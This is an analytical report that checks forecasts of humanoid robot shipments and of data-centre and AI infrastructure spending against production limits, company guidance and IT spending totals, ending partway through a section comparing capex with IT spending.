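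Berg Insight, a market research firm, expects annual humanoid robot shipments to grow from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). It expects the average price to fall from about $56,000 to $21,000 and the market to be worth $554 billion in 2040. The 16,000 is probably the figure for 2025, because Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 alone, and Berg's stated growth rate of 63.7% fits fifteen years of growth, not fourteen.

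Morgan Stanley forecasts a billion humanoid robots in 2050. About 930 million would do simple, repetitive work, mostly in industry and commerce, and only 80 million would be in homes. China would have 302.3 million and the United States 77.7 million. In the United States, the bank expects 3% of households earning $50,000 to $75,000 to own one, compared with 33% of those earning more than $200,000. It expects only 3% of Chinese households to own one and puts the number of household robots there at about 4 million. But 3% of China's nearly 500 million households would be about 15 million.

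The forecast of a billion humanoids has also been oddly stable. A year after publishing it, and after doubling its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026, the bank still expected exactly 302.3 million humanoids in China in 2050. It evidently doesn't use near-term data to set the long-range figure. That is defensible if the figure represents how many jobs robots could eventually do, but then strong sales in 2026 are no reason to believe the billion forecast.

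The bank raised its estimate of the market's value from $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion without changing the number of robots. Jonas and Zhong describe the $5 trillion as the replacement value of robots sold into a population of a billion. If robots last ten years, owners would replace 100 million a year, spending $5 trillion a year at the bank's 2050 price of $50,000 each. To reach $7.5 trillion, either the price would have to be $75,000 or annual sales would have to be 150 million. Both estimates would also require most buyers to pay the price for high-income countries, although the bank thinks robots could cost as little as $15,000 in poorer ones.

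Morgan Stanley's public summary is inconsistent about whether the $5 trillion market includes repair, maintenance and support. RBC Capital Markets, another investment bank, forecasts a $9 trillion market in 2050, with more than 60% of it in China, according to Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. Morgan Stanley expects China to have only 30% of the robots.

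Bank of America forecasts 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060, far more than Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2050, mostly because it expects many more in homes. It expects 62% of its robots, about 1.9 billion, to work in households. The remaining 1.1 billion or so is close to the 930 million that Morgan Stanley expects outside homes by 2050. Morgan Stanley expects only 80 million household robots that year, so household ownership would have to grow 23-fold in a decade to reach Bank of America's 2060 figure.

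Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a conference in October 2024 that there would be at least 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040, which would be more than one for every person on Earth. He said they would cost $20,000 to $25,000 each.

### Could factories build that many?

If humanoid robots last ten years, keeping a billion in service takes 100 million new ones a year. Makers would have to average that many throughout the 2040s to reach a billion by the end of 2050, because any robot built earlier would have worn out by then. If robots last only five years, makers would have to average 200 million a year in the late 2040s.

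The same reasoning rules out Musk's date of 2040 for ten billion robots. Makers would have to ship an average of a billion a year in the 2030s, but even Bank of America expects them to ship only 1.2 million in 2030. No factory-building programme has ever come close to raising output that much in a few years.

Morgan Stanley's 13 million in 2035 is much easier to reach. If shipments hit IDC's 750,000 in 2030 and then grew 40% a year, about 13 million robots would be in use five years later. From there, getting to a billion by 2050 takes growth of about 34% a year for fifteen years:

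13 million × 1.336^15 ≈ 1 billion

This rate is lower than any in the 2030 forecasts, but makers would still have to build about 265 million robots in 2050 alone. About 250 million would add to the total in use, and about 15 million would replace robots that had worn out.

Steady growth followed by a sudden stop would also ruin the makers. If the world had enough robots at the end of 2050, sales in 2051 would only be replacements for the robots sold in 2041, or about 20 million. Companies with factories for 265 million robots a year would lose more than 90% of their sales. On a plausible path, sales growth has to slow well before the total reaches a billion, so more of the growth has to come early. Even if shipments reached the 26 million that Berg Insight forecasts for 2040, sales would have to grow by about 24% a year through the 2040s to reach a billion robots. From the 2.6 million that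 Omdia forecasts for 2035, they would have to grow by about 37% a year until 2050.

An average of 100 million humanoids a year is slightly more than the world's annual output of cars and other motor vehicles, which is roughly 90 million. If a full-size humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and a car 1,500, the robots would use less than 5% as much material as the vehicles. Companies sold 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, so factories can already make tens of millions of robots a year, though these are mainly simple machines such as vacuum cleaners.

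The IFR counted 542,000 industrial robot installations in 2024 and expects 806,000 in 2029. Bank of America's forecast therefore implies that humanoids will outsell industrial robots within about four years, although industrial robots have been on sale for more than six decades. Today 5 million industrial robots are in use, and a billion humanoids would be 200 times as many.

Precision parts could hold production back more than steel or assembly lines. An industrial robot typically has six powered joints, so 600,000 robots need about 3.6 million. If a humanoid has 30, 100 million humanoids need 3 billion, more than 800 times as many. Morgan Stanley says that nearly every robot developer depends on China and other parts of Asia for critical components, and that few American companies supply screws, reducers (the gears that slow a motor and increase its force), motors or batteries. Parts makers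 could expand over 24 years, as battery makers did for electric cars, but only if they see steady orders, which depend on how useful the robots are.

### Brooks's objections

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, has called Musk's vision of domestic robots "pure fantasy thinking". In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he objects to the industry's plans over dexterity, safety and form.

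Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope that robots will learn to use their hands largely from videos of people at work, but he argues that more video won't help, because it records how a hand moves and not what it feels. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, which let a person notice that a glass is slipping or that a screw has caught its thread. Computers learned to recognise speech and images from huge collections of recordings, and engineers already knew how to record sound and pictures well, but there is no comparable tradition of recording touch.

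Brooks worries about the safety of walking robots. They stay upright by pushing hard and fast with powerful motors, and a person standing close by can be hurt when one stumbles. The danger grows quickly with size, because a robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. The problem has been modest so far because the machines have been small, but Morgan Stanley expects most Chinese humanoids to be full-size from 2028.

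He also expects successful robots to have wheels and to look less and less human, even if people still call them humanoids. Galbot, which ranks third by shipments, launched a two-armed wheeled robot for heavy industrial work in January 2026, and TechRepublic reports that other Chinese companies are also choosing wheels for stability and cost.

This last objection counts against the forecasts only if humanoids must have legs. The IFR's definition allows wheels, so under it Morgan Stanley's number could be right even if the robots have wheels, as Brooks expects. But the bank describes humanoids as having legs, so a world full of wheeled robots would not fulfil its forecast.

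### The replies

The case for humanoids has three main parts: falling costs, ageing populations and better robot learning.

Humanoid robots have become cheaper faster than even optimists expected. In 2025 Morgan Stanley expected a humanoid in a rich country to cost about $150,000 in 2028. Bank of America estimates that one of the West's pilot-stage robots already costs $90,000 to $100,000 to build. The parts for a Chinese one cost about $35,000 in 2025, and the bank expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Unitree sells its robots for about $25,000 on average, with a gross margin of roughly 60%, so each costs about $10,000 to make. American buyers may not benefit fully, because recent US rules generally stop new foreign-made models of advanced robots from getting the approval they need for import or sale.

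A robot that is cheap to rent can still cost more than a human worker if it is slow and often needs help. The Norwegian company 1X rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month. If the robot works 40 hours a week, that is less than $3 an hour, far below wages in any rich country. Suppose, as an invented example, that it works at half a person's speed and that an operator paid $30 an hour sometimes has to take control. If the operator is in control 10% of the time, work that would take a person an hour costs about $12. At 50%, it costs about $36, more than paying a person $30 to do it.

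In this example the robot saves money only if it needs help less than about 40% of the time. Halving the rent would raise that limit to only 45%, while doubling the robot's speed would raise it to 90%. So once robots are this cheap, further price cuts matter much less than speed and reliability.

Evidence from factories in 2026 suggests that robots haven't yet met this standard in most places. The IFR's September announcement says that most applications are specialised and often need a human to control the robot remotely. It adds that humanoids are expensive to train and maintain, and that buyers, especially in industry, still have little financial reason to choose them. Carmakers are among the keenest early customers, but Bieller says their pilots use single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant. Smart Analytics Global is more optimistic about industrial use than its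 competitors, but it still lists reliability and accurate handling of objects among the unsolved problems.

**Ageing populations.** Bank of America's analysts expect labour shortages, rising wages and high staff turnover to make humanoids attractive even before they match human ability. Employers who can't find workers will tolerate a slower robot. But a shortage of workers should help every kind of automation, and recent figures for industrial robots don't fit that expectation well. In 2025 installations fell 19% in Japan, 8% in Germany and 1% in South Korea, the standard examples of countries with shrinking workforces. Installations rose 11% worldwide and 20% in China. Demand for cars and electronics, investment plans and government policy evidently matter more from year to year than demography, though ageing could still have a large effect over 25 years.

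Recent AI models for robots are the most direct answer to Brooks. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers are now combining these models with world models, which predict what will happen if the robot makes a given movement. Counterpoint says the combination makes robots steadier in changing surroundings and lets them take on new tasks with few or no examples.

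Some humanoid robots have reached workplaces. AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Galbot announced successful tests on the production lines of the battery maker CATL in March 2026. A representative of X-Humanoid, a robotics centre in Beijing, told Tao and Zhang that its robots can read work orders and inspect electrical cabinets by themselves, and that they are in use in several provinces. These accounts come from the robots' makers, and a successful test doesn't show how often a robot would fail over a year of shifts. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, has raised its 2026 target for its industrial Walker S robots from 2,000 to 3,000 units to 5,000, but it delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year.

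Humanoid robots do best today at moving materials, sorting and inspection, which mostly require little dexterity. That weakens Brooks's objection for the near future, because humanoids could sell in the hundreds of thousands without fine dexterity, but it gives much less support to a forecast of a billion. Morgan Stanley's forecast requires 930 million humanoids in simple, structured work, nearly one for every four of the world's 4 billion workers. Other machines also compete best in that kind of work. The International Federation of Robotics argued in May 2026 that conventional robots are better at repetitive factory tasks that need speed and millimetre precision, and it expects no mass adoption of humanoids in factories or homes in the near or medium term. The federation has an interest in this view because its members include makers of conventional robots, but the argument is sound. A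 humanoid justifies its cost by moving between varied tasks in places designed for people, and dexterity and safety matter most for those tasks.

Counterpoint's forecast for 2027 will be an early test. The firm expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to account for 72% of that year's installations. Manufacturing and logistics accounted for 18% in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple within about a year.

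## How much will be spent on data centres?

In April 2025, McKinsey forecast that $6.7 trillion would be spent on data centres by 2030. Comparing the forecast's early years with what companies have spent and plan to spend suggests that the total is more likely to be too low than too high, although rising prices explain part of the difference.

### How McKinsey reached $6.7 trillion

McKinsey starts its forecast with the electrical capacity of data centres. In its central scenario, demand for capacity rises from 82 gigawatts in 2025 to 219 gigawatts in 2030, and AI's part of that demand rises from 44 to 156 gigawatts. Nvidia, which sells data-centre chips, is one of the sources for these demand figures.

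McKinsey then works out what the new capacity would cost. The last column of this table shows the cost of AI data centres in each scenario divided by the capacity added.

| Scenario | AI capacity added | AI investment | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |
| Middle | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
| High | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |

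All three scenarios fit a formula of about $1.2 trillion regardless of growth, plus $32 billion to $33 billion for each added gigawatt. The fixed amount may be the cost of replacing older chips by 2030, which companies would have to do however much they expanded. The figures for conventional computing support this explanation. McKinsey forecasts $1.5 trillion of spending for 26 gigawatts of growth, or $58 billion per gigawatt. That is more per gigawatt than for AI, even though ordinary servers use cheaper chips, so much of the money presumably replaces old servers.

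McKinsey's total covers six calendar years, not "the next five years" as it writes, because the 125 gigawatts include 13 added in 2025. Average spending is therefore about $1.1 trillion a year. Dividing the total by five would give $1.3 trillion.

The cost per gigawatt is close to more recent estimates. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), prices the parts separately. It assumes one Nvidia Rubin chip costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3,000 watts. A gigawatt would run about 333,000 of them, at a cost of $27 billion. The building adds $15 billion. New power supply adds $3 billion, since cooling and other equipment need another 20% on top of the electricity the chips use.

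That makes $45 billion for a gigawatt of computing equipment, or $37 billion for a gigawatt of total power, including cooling. McKinsey's $42 billion average consists of about $25 billion for hardware and $17 billion for everything else, so the two estimates have similar breakdowns as well as similar totals. A later Goldman Sachs study also used $42 billion and tested values from $34 billion to $51 billion, according to 赵's *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*.

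These are model assumptions, and real projects' costs can differ considerably. Lee and Greenbaum estimate that traditional cloud buildings cost about $10 million per megawatt and the newest AI buildings cost $15 million to $20 million. At the top of that range, a gigawatt of computing equipment would cost $50 billion.

McKinsey's total includes power plants and transmission lines, which utilities often pay for. It leaves out some spending by data-centre operators and AI developers, including on software and automation, because the firm couldn't separate it from their research budgets. McKinsey therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low.

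When the forecast came out, some people in the industry thought it was too high. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the data-centre developer Applied Digital, said in IT Brew's *Is $7 trillion really the magic number* that it would be "a hard number to hit" because it is difficult to build data centres and find enough power for them. Steven Lim of NTT Global Data Centers called it "not out of bounds" if demand kept growing, but he doubted there were enough skilled workers.

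### Who the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 cover

Forecasts for the next year or two usually add up the capital spending of a few large cloud companies. Much of the difference between forecasts comes from which companies they include.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, counts the most companies. It expects nine companies to spend more than $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026). Its forecast for 2027 is $1.531 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：九大云服务供应商 2027 年资本支出总额有望突破 1.5 万亿美元* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts only five companies, all American, and expects them to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, compared with an average analyst forecast of $1.1 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).

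S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) adds Elon Musk's SpaceX to the American group. The $1.3 trillion must be spending in 2027, not a running total, because the four largest companies alone plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 and expect to spend more the year after. A total for the two years would be far above $1.3 trillion.

| Source | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
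|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | No figure |
| Analyst consensus | The same four and Oracle | $794 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | The same five | | $1.2 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | The same five and SpaceX | | Over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | The same five and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | $1.53 trillion |

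*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the guidance that four companies gave with their results in late October. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Together the four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months.

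Google and Meta would need to spend much more in the fourth quarter than in the third to meet their guidance. Google would need to spend $63 billion to $73 billion, up from $51 billion, and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion, up from $35 billion. Either could miss its target without changing its plans if deliveries slipped from December to January. Microsoft has already cut its figure by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

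The companies have not given spending totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion that year. That would be growth of about 37%, though growth of 25% or 60% would also fit the companies' descriptions.

TrendForce's 2026 figure of $957 billion looks somewhat high beside the companies' guidance. In August, TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) put the five North American companies' share of the total at nearly 90%. The same share of $957 billion would be about $860 billion. Subtracting the other four companies' guidance leaves around $130 billion for Oracle, but Goldman Sachs expects Oracle to spend only $165 billion in 2026 and 2027 combined. TrendForce may count leased equipment that the guidance omits,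 or its figure may be tens of billions of dollars too high.

Even so, TrendForce has erred over the past year by forecasting too little spending. *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) raised the forecast in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), and *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) raised it again.

| Date of forecast | Companies | Spending in 2026 | Growth on 2025 |
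|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | $520 billion | 24% |
| February 2026 | 8 | $710 billion | 61% |
| May 2026 | 9 | $830 billion | 79% |
| August 2026 | 9 | $887 billion | 90% |
| October 2026 | 9 | $957 billion | 106% |

The ninth company is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Its addition accounts for only about a tenth of the $437 billion increase. Less than three months before the year began, TrendForce's forecast was little more than half its current one.

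The consensus forecast for 2027 has risen almost as quickly. In June it was $920 billion, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*, and Goldman Sachs's base case was $1.1 trillion. By September the consensus had reached $1.1 trillion and Goldman's forecast was $1.2 trillion.

Goldman's strategist Ryan Hammond based the bank's June figure on the assumption that AI investment would reach 2–3% of economic output, as investment in building the railways and the car industry had. He didn't use orders or building plans. His high case of $1.4 trillion was based on the cash the companies generate and how much they could borrow in the bond market. This top-down method produced a better forecast than the consensus mainly because it allowed for a large increase, but it doesn't show when the growth will end.

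### McKinsey's forecast against actual spending

TrendForce's growth rate implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. Adding its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 brings the three-year total to about $2.95 trillion, or 44% of McKinsey's $6.7 trillion for 2025 to 2030. The remaining $3.75 trillion would require an average of $1.25 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030. If the nine companies kept spending at their 2027 rate, their total would reach about $7.5 trillion by the end of 2030.

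Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses and delivery vans, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) removes ordinary investment by subtracting what the American cloud companies spent in 2022, before the AI boom. 卜's *8000亿资本开支不是顶？* puts that spending at more than $150 billion.

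The next table compares TrendForce's figures, minus $150 billion a year, with McKinsey's middle scenario. The comparison assumes that yearly additions of AI capacity grow at a constant rate from 13 gigawatts in 2025 to 31 in 2030, and that each gigawatt costs $42 billion.

| | McKinsey: AI capacity added | McKinsey: implied cost | Nine companies: AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 GW | $540 billion | $315 billion |
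| 2026 | 15 GW | $640 billion | $810 billion |
| 2027 | 18 GW | $770 billion | $1.38 trillion |
| Total | 47 GW | $1.95 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

The nine companies spent less in 2025 than McKinsey's figures imply, though other investors would have made up some of the difference. In 2027 they are on course to spend nearly twice the implied amount. To reach McKinsey's middle figure of $5.2 trillion for AI, their AI spending would have to average $0.9 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030, 35% less than in 2027. It would have to average about 70% less than in 2027 to match the low scenario, and 30% more to match the high one.

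Subtracting $250 billion a year for ordinary spending, instead of $150 billion, changes the result little. Even then, their AI spending could fall by about a fifth after 2027 and still reach McKinsey's middle figure.

The nine companies are also only part of the market. McKinsey's total covers the whole world, including power suppliers, specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and governments. Goldman Sachs tries to include these other investors and estimates that AI investment worldwide will be about $1 trillion in 2026. It checked this estimate using the profits of AI suppliers, which gave $1.06 trillion, and national accounts and trade data, which gave $1.0 trillion.

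Goldman expects worldwide AI investment to rise from 0.9% of global output in 2026 to 1.3% (roughly $1.5 trillion) in 2027 and 1.4% (roughly $1.7 trillion) in 2028. At that pace, cumulative spending would pass McKinsey's $5.2 trillion for AI some time in 2029, a year or more earlier than McKinsey forecast.

Most of these sums are still forecasts, and a slump in 2027 would change the comparison. So far, the nine companies spent $465 billion in 2025 and the largest four spent $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $980 billion in total. On that evidence alone, McKinsey's total is plausible but far from certain. Reaching it no longer requires spending to keep rising after 2027, as it did in April 2025.

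### Price and quantity

McKinsey forecast how many gigawatts would be built and then what they would cost. If each gigawatt costs more than it expected, companies could spend more than it forecast and still build less. At $53 billion per gigawatt, for instance, the $2.5 trillion in the table would buy 47 gigawatts, the same amount as in McKinsey's scenario.

In August TrendForce expected the nine companies it tracks to spend nearly 50% more in 2027 than in 2026. In October it raised this to 60%, because it expects makers to charge more for complete servers and shortages have made parts more expensive. Some suppliers also want payment in advance, which moves some of the cloud companies' spending into 2027 from a later year. None of these reasons involves buying more servers.

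The 2027 forecast rose by about $200 billion between August and October. Roughly half of the increase came from the higher growth rate and half from the higher starting figure for 2026.

TrendForce expects spending on AI servers to grow much faster than the number shipped. It forecasts that shipments will rise by almost 36% in 2027 and their total value by 92%, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, so the average price per server would rise by about 41%. In 2026, cloud companies' capital spending is growing by 106%, while AI server shipments are growing by only 32%.

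Part of the 41% pays for better machines. TrendForce expects customers in 2027 to buy mainly whole racks of the latest Nvidia and AMD chips. These racks do more work than earlier systems. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so computing power can rise faster than spending even when prices rise. Server counts don't measure that improvement, and dollar totals combine it with rising prices for parts.

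Memory is the clearest case of price inflation. TrendForce estimates that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and will rise by about another 270% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). Together, those increases make the same memory about six times as expensive as in mid-2025. TrendForce expects output of server memory and high-bandwidth memory, measured by how much data the chips can hold, to rise only 27% in 2027.

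TrendForce also estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The second figure is hard to believe. On TrendForce's August forecasts, nine companies would have to spend about $940 billion on memory in 2027. Gartner (2026) expects memory makers' revenue from all customers to pass $1 trillion that year, so the nine would be buying most of the world's memory by value, leaving little for phone makers, computer makers and other buyers.

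Google's accounts give another reason for doubt. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest to data centres. Memory is only one part of a server, so it could hardly take 68% of the whole budget a year later unless Google almost stopped paying for processors and buildings.

Based on Microsoft's figures, the effect appears smaller. In May, TrendForce attributed about $25 billion (13%) of the company's planned $190 billion in spending to more expensive components. Lee and Greenbaum think that even large swings in memory prices have little effect on total spending over several years, because new factories will eventually bring prices down. But their model used data from March, before most of the 2026 price increase.

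If prices fall back, spending could drop in 2028 or 2029 without a fall in the number of machines delivered. Extrapolating from 2027 spending would project the high prices caused by the shortage as well as the demand.

### Announced projects and finished ones

Capital spending figures cover money that companies have paid or expect to pay soon. Adding up announcements of new data centres gives much larger totals, partly because several companies can announce the same project.

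A hypothetical data centre campus uses a gigawatt of power and costs $42 billion. A cloud company announces the whole project at $42 billion, and the developer announces $15 billion for the buildings. An AI company announces that it will pay $70 billion to rent the computing power for several years, and a utility announces a $3 billion power plant. Each statement is accurate, but their total is $130 billion, about three times what the campus costs.

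Fitzgerald describes data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta has committed to pay 20% of that, about $8 billion, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Counting only Meta's capital spending could miss the $33 billion its partners provide, while adding Meta's rent to the full building cost would count much of the same investment twice. To avoid such double counting, Goldman Sachs leaves certain leases out of its worldwide estimate, although it warns that some companies don't report them separately.

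Long-term commitments cause a similar problem. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, nearly five times its planned capital spending for 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. The purchase commitments cover several years and include energy and inventory for the chip systems that Google sells to others. They are good evidence that Google intends to keep spending, but the cost of a server it has promised to buy becomes capital spending on delivery, so adding the commitments to a capital spending forecast would count that server twice.

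赵 mentions about $3 trillion of commitments outside the cloud companies' balance sheets. Goldman's September study leaves these out when it calculates the return on the companies' investment. They exceed the $1.73 trillion of capital spending the study forecasts for six companies in 2026 and 2027, though the two sums may overlap.

Some announced projects are delayed, scaled back or never built. A developer can announce a data centre at little cost, but needs permits, a grid connection, specialised workers and equipment such as transformers and turbines to finish it. Developers may also request power at several sites and build only at the one that gets connected first, so utilities can receive requests for far more data centres than will be built.

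Lee and Greenbaum expect these bottlenecks to delay projects without greatly reducing total spending. Some workarounds raise spending, such as when a company builds its own generators because the grid connection is years away. In their worse case, so many projects stall that investors begin to doubt whether customers will arrive in time to pay for them, and companies then postpone or shrink their plans. They think conditions are closer to the milder case, but warn that "the buffer is not wide".

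Forecasts based on capital spending avoid most of these problems, at least for the current year. But much of the forecast spending for 2028 depends on sites that still need power, so the difference between planned and finished data centres matters more in forecasts for later years.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

The accounting and consulting firm PwC forecasts the largest total in its *Data centre outlook*: $31.6 trillion of capital spending, with a range from about $22 trillion to nearly $50 trillion. PwC's *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* confirms that the forecast covers 2026 to 2050, so the central figure averages $1.26 trillion a year. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, built the model, which covers 46 countries and territories.

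PwC's headline total is huge, but its near-term figures are among the lowest. It expects spending of about $800 billion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050. But TrendForce estimates that nine companies alone will spend $957 billion in 2026, and the research firm Dell'Oro expects worldwide data-centre spending above $1 trillion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). If forecasts for 2027 are even roughly right, spending would have to fall by 2030 to match PwC's figure.

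About 85% of the $31.6 trillion comes after 2030, and most of it pays for replacing equipment. PwC assumes that servers and AI chips last four to six years, so a building that stands for 20 years needs three to five sets of them. Each dollar spent on construction leads to about $12 of equipment spending over time. Equipment's share of the total rises from 70% in 2026 to 93% in 2050.

The replacement argument is sound, but the amount depends on how long the hardware lasts. McKinsey's middle scenario includes $3.1 trillion of AI hardware by 2030. If that hardware lasts five years, replacing it would cost $620 billion a year, even if the industry stopped expanding. The figure would be $775 billion with a four-year life and $517 billion with a six-year life. Lee and Greenbaum consider the life of the chips the most important assumption in any long-range estimate. High rental prices for older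 Nvidia chips suggest they last at least five or six years, though the current shortage of computing power may be raising those prices.

But a company replaces worn-out chips only if they earned enough to justify buying more. PwC's slow-adoption case lowers total spending by roughly $10 trillion and leaves large data centres half empty. In another scenario, severe restrictions on trade in chips cut annual spending in 2030 to about half the central forecast, and the total to $25.5 trillion. If governments instead insisted on keeping essential computing at home, the total would fall only to $29.5 trillion, since much of the spending would move to other countries.

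If PwC's figures include inflation of 2% a year, $1.8 trillion in 2050 would buy about as much as $1.1 trillion does today. Spending would then hardly grow in real terms after 2030.

investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects four companies to spend more than $5 trillion through the end of the decade. Goldman Sachs's September study projects that six companies will spend $4.14 trillion from 2028 to 2030. Lee and Greenbaum use analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales to estimate spending of $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, but they present this as a scenario for testing assumptions, not as a forecast.

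| Source | What it covers | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | All data centres, 2030 | $1.1 trillion |
| McKinsey, middle scenario | AI data centres, 2030 (31 GW at $42 billion) | $1.3 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | Six companies' AI spending, average for 2028–30 | $1.4 trillion |
| Lee and Greenbaum | AI data centres and power, 2031 | $1.6 trillion |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia | AI infrastructure, by 2030 | $3–4 trillion |

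Huang's range could mean a five-year total or yearly spending by the end of the decade. It already looks too low as a five-year total, because TrendForce's nine companies would spend about $2.5 trillion in 2026 and 2027 alone and, at the same rate, would pass $4 trillion during 2028.

As a yearly figure, it is two to three times what the other forecasters expect. To reach it, spending would have to grow by 25% to 38% a year from $1.53 trillion in 2027 until 2030. That is slower than growth in 2026, so it is not absurd. But S&P Global Ratings and Goldman Sachs expect growth to slow from 2028. S&P also expects the six largest cloud companies to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

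The amount of construction is harder to believe than the growth rate. At $42 billion per gigawatt, $3.5 trillion would pay for about 83 gigawatts a year. TrendForce puts the power capacity of all the world's data centres at about 155 gigawatts in 2026, so the industry would be adding more than half of that each year. If the price of a gigawatt doubled, Huang's spending forecast could be right with half as much construction.

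## How do these sums compare with existing ICT spending?

Spending on information and communication technology (ICT) covers devices, data-centre equipment, software, IT services and telecoms. Gartner, which calls this IT spending, expects it to total $6.39 trillion worldwide in 2026 and $7.35 trillion in 2027, as Gibson (2026) reports in *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*. Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest $1.5 trillion in AI in 2027. That amount equals about a fifth of Gartner's 2027 total but is not a share of it, because IT totals leave out buildings and power plants and count some computing twice.

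### What the world spends on IT

The 2026 and 2027 figures below are from Gartner's October forecast. The 2025 figures come from that forecast's growth rates, and the 2024 figures come from growth rates that Gartner (2026) published in February. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre systems | 330 | 510 | 880 | 1,370 |
| Devices | 720 | 790 | 850 | 920 |
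| Software | 1,120 | 1,270 | 1,460 | 1,680 |
| Services, including rented cloud infrastructure | 1,610 | 1,710 | 1,850 | 2,000 |
| Communications services | 1,260 | 1,300 | 1,350 | 1,390 |
| Total | 5,040 | 5,580 | 6,390 | 7,350 |

Total ICT spending was roughly $4.7 trillion in 2023, including about $240 billion for data-centre systems (servers, storage and network equipment). The share spent on these systems would rise from 5% in 2023 to 19% in 2027. Spending on everything else would grow by a healthy but unexceptional 8.6% in both 2026 and 2027.

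Some of the growth comes from the rise in memory prices, which Gartner expects to hold back demand.

Nearly all of the recent increase in Gartner's forecast also came from data-centre systems. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) expected total spending of $6.08 trillion in 2026, including $582 billion for data-centre systems. A year later, the forecast total was $307 billion higher, and data-centre systems accounted for $297 billion of the increase.

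IDC has at least three totals. *Worldwide IT Market on Course for Strongest Performance Since 1996* (Minton, 2025) puts 2025 spending on IT, meaning hardware, software and IT services, at $4.25 trillion. Gartner's 2025 total is similar, at about $4.3 trillion, when communications services are excluded. IDC's ICT total for 2025 is almost $7 trillion because it adds telecoms and business services. *Global ICT Spend to Reach $4 Trillion in 2026* (Minonne and Siviero, 2026) gives a third total, which IDC expects to pass $6 trillion by 2029. This one excludes consumer spending, so its $4 trillion for 2026 can't be compared directly with the $7 trillion for 2025.

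### Why capex can't simply be divided by IT spending

Capital spending on a data centre includes the building and power infrastructure, which Gartner and IDC don't count as IT. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, prices a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion in a draft paper, *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). The building costs $2.2 billion, the power infrastructure $0.4 billion, and the servers and other IT equipment $5.6 billion. Only the IT equipment, about two-thirds of the cost, belongs in an IT total.

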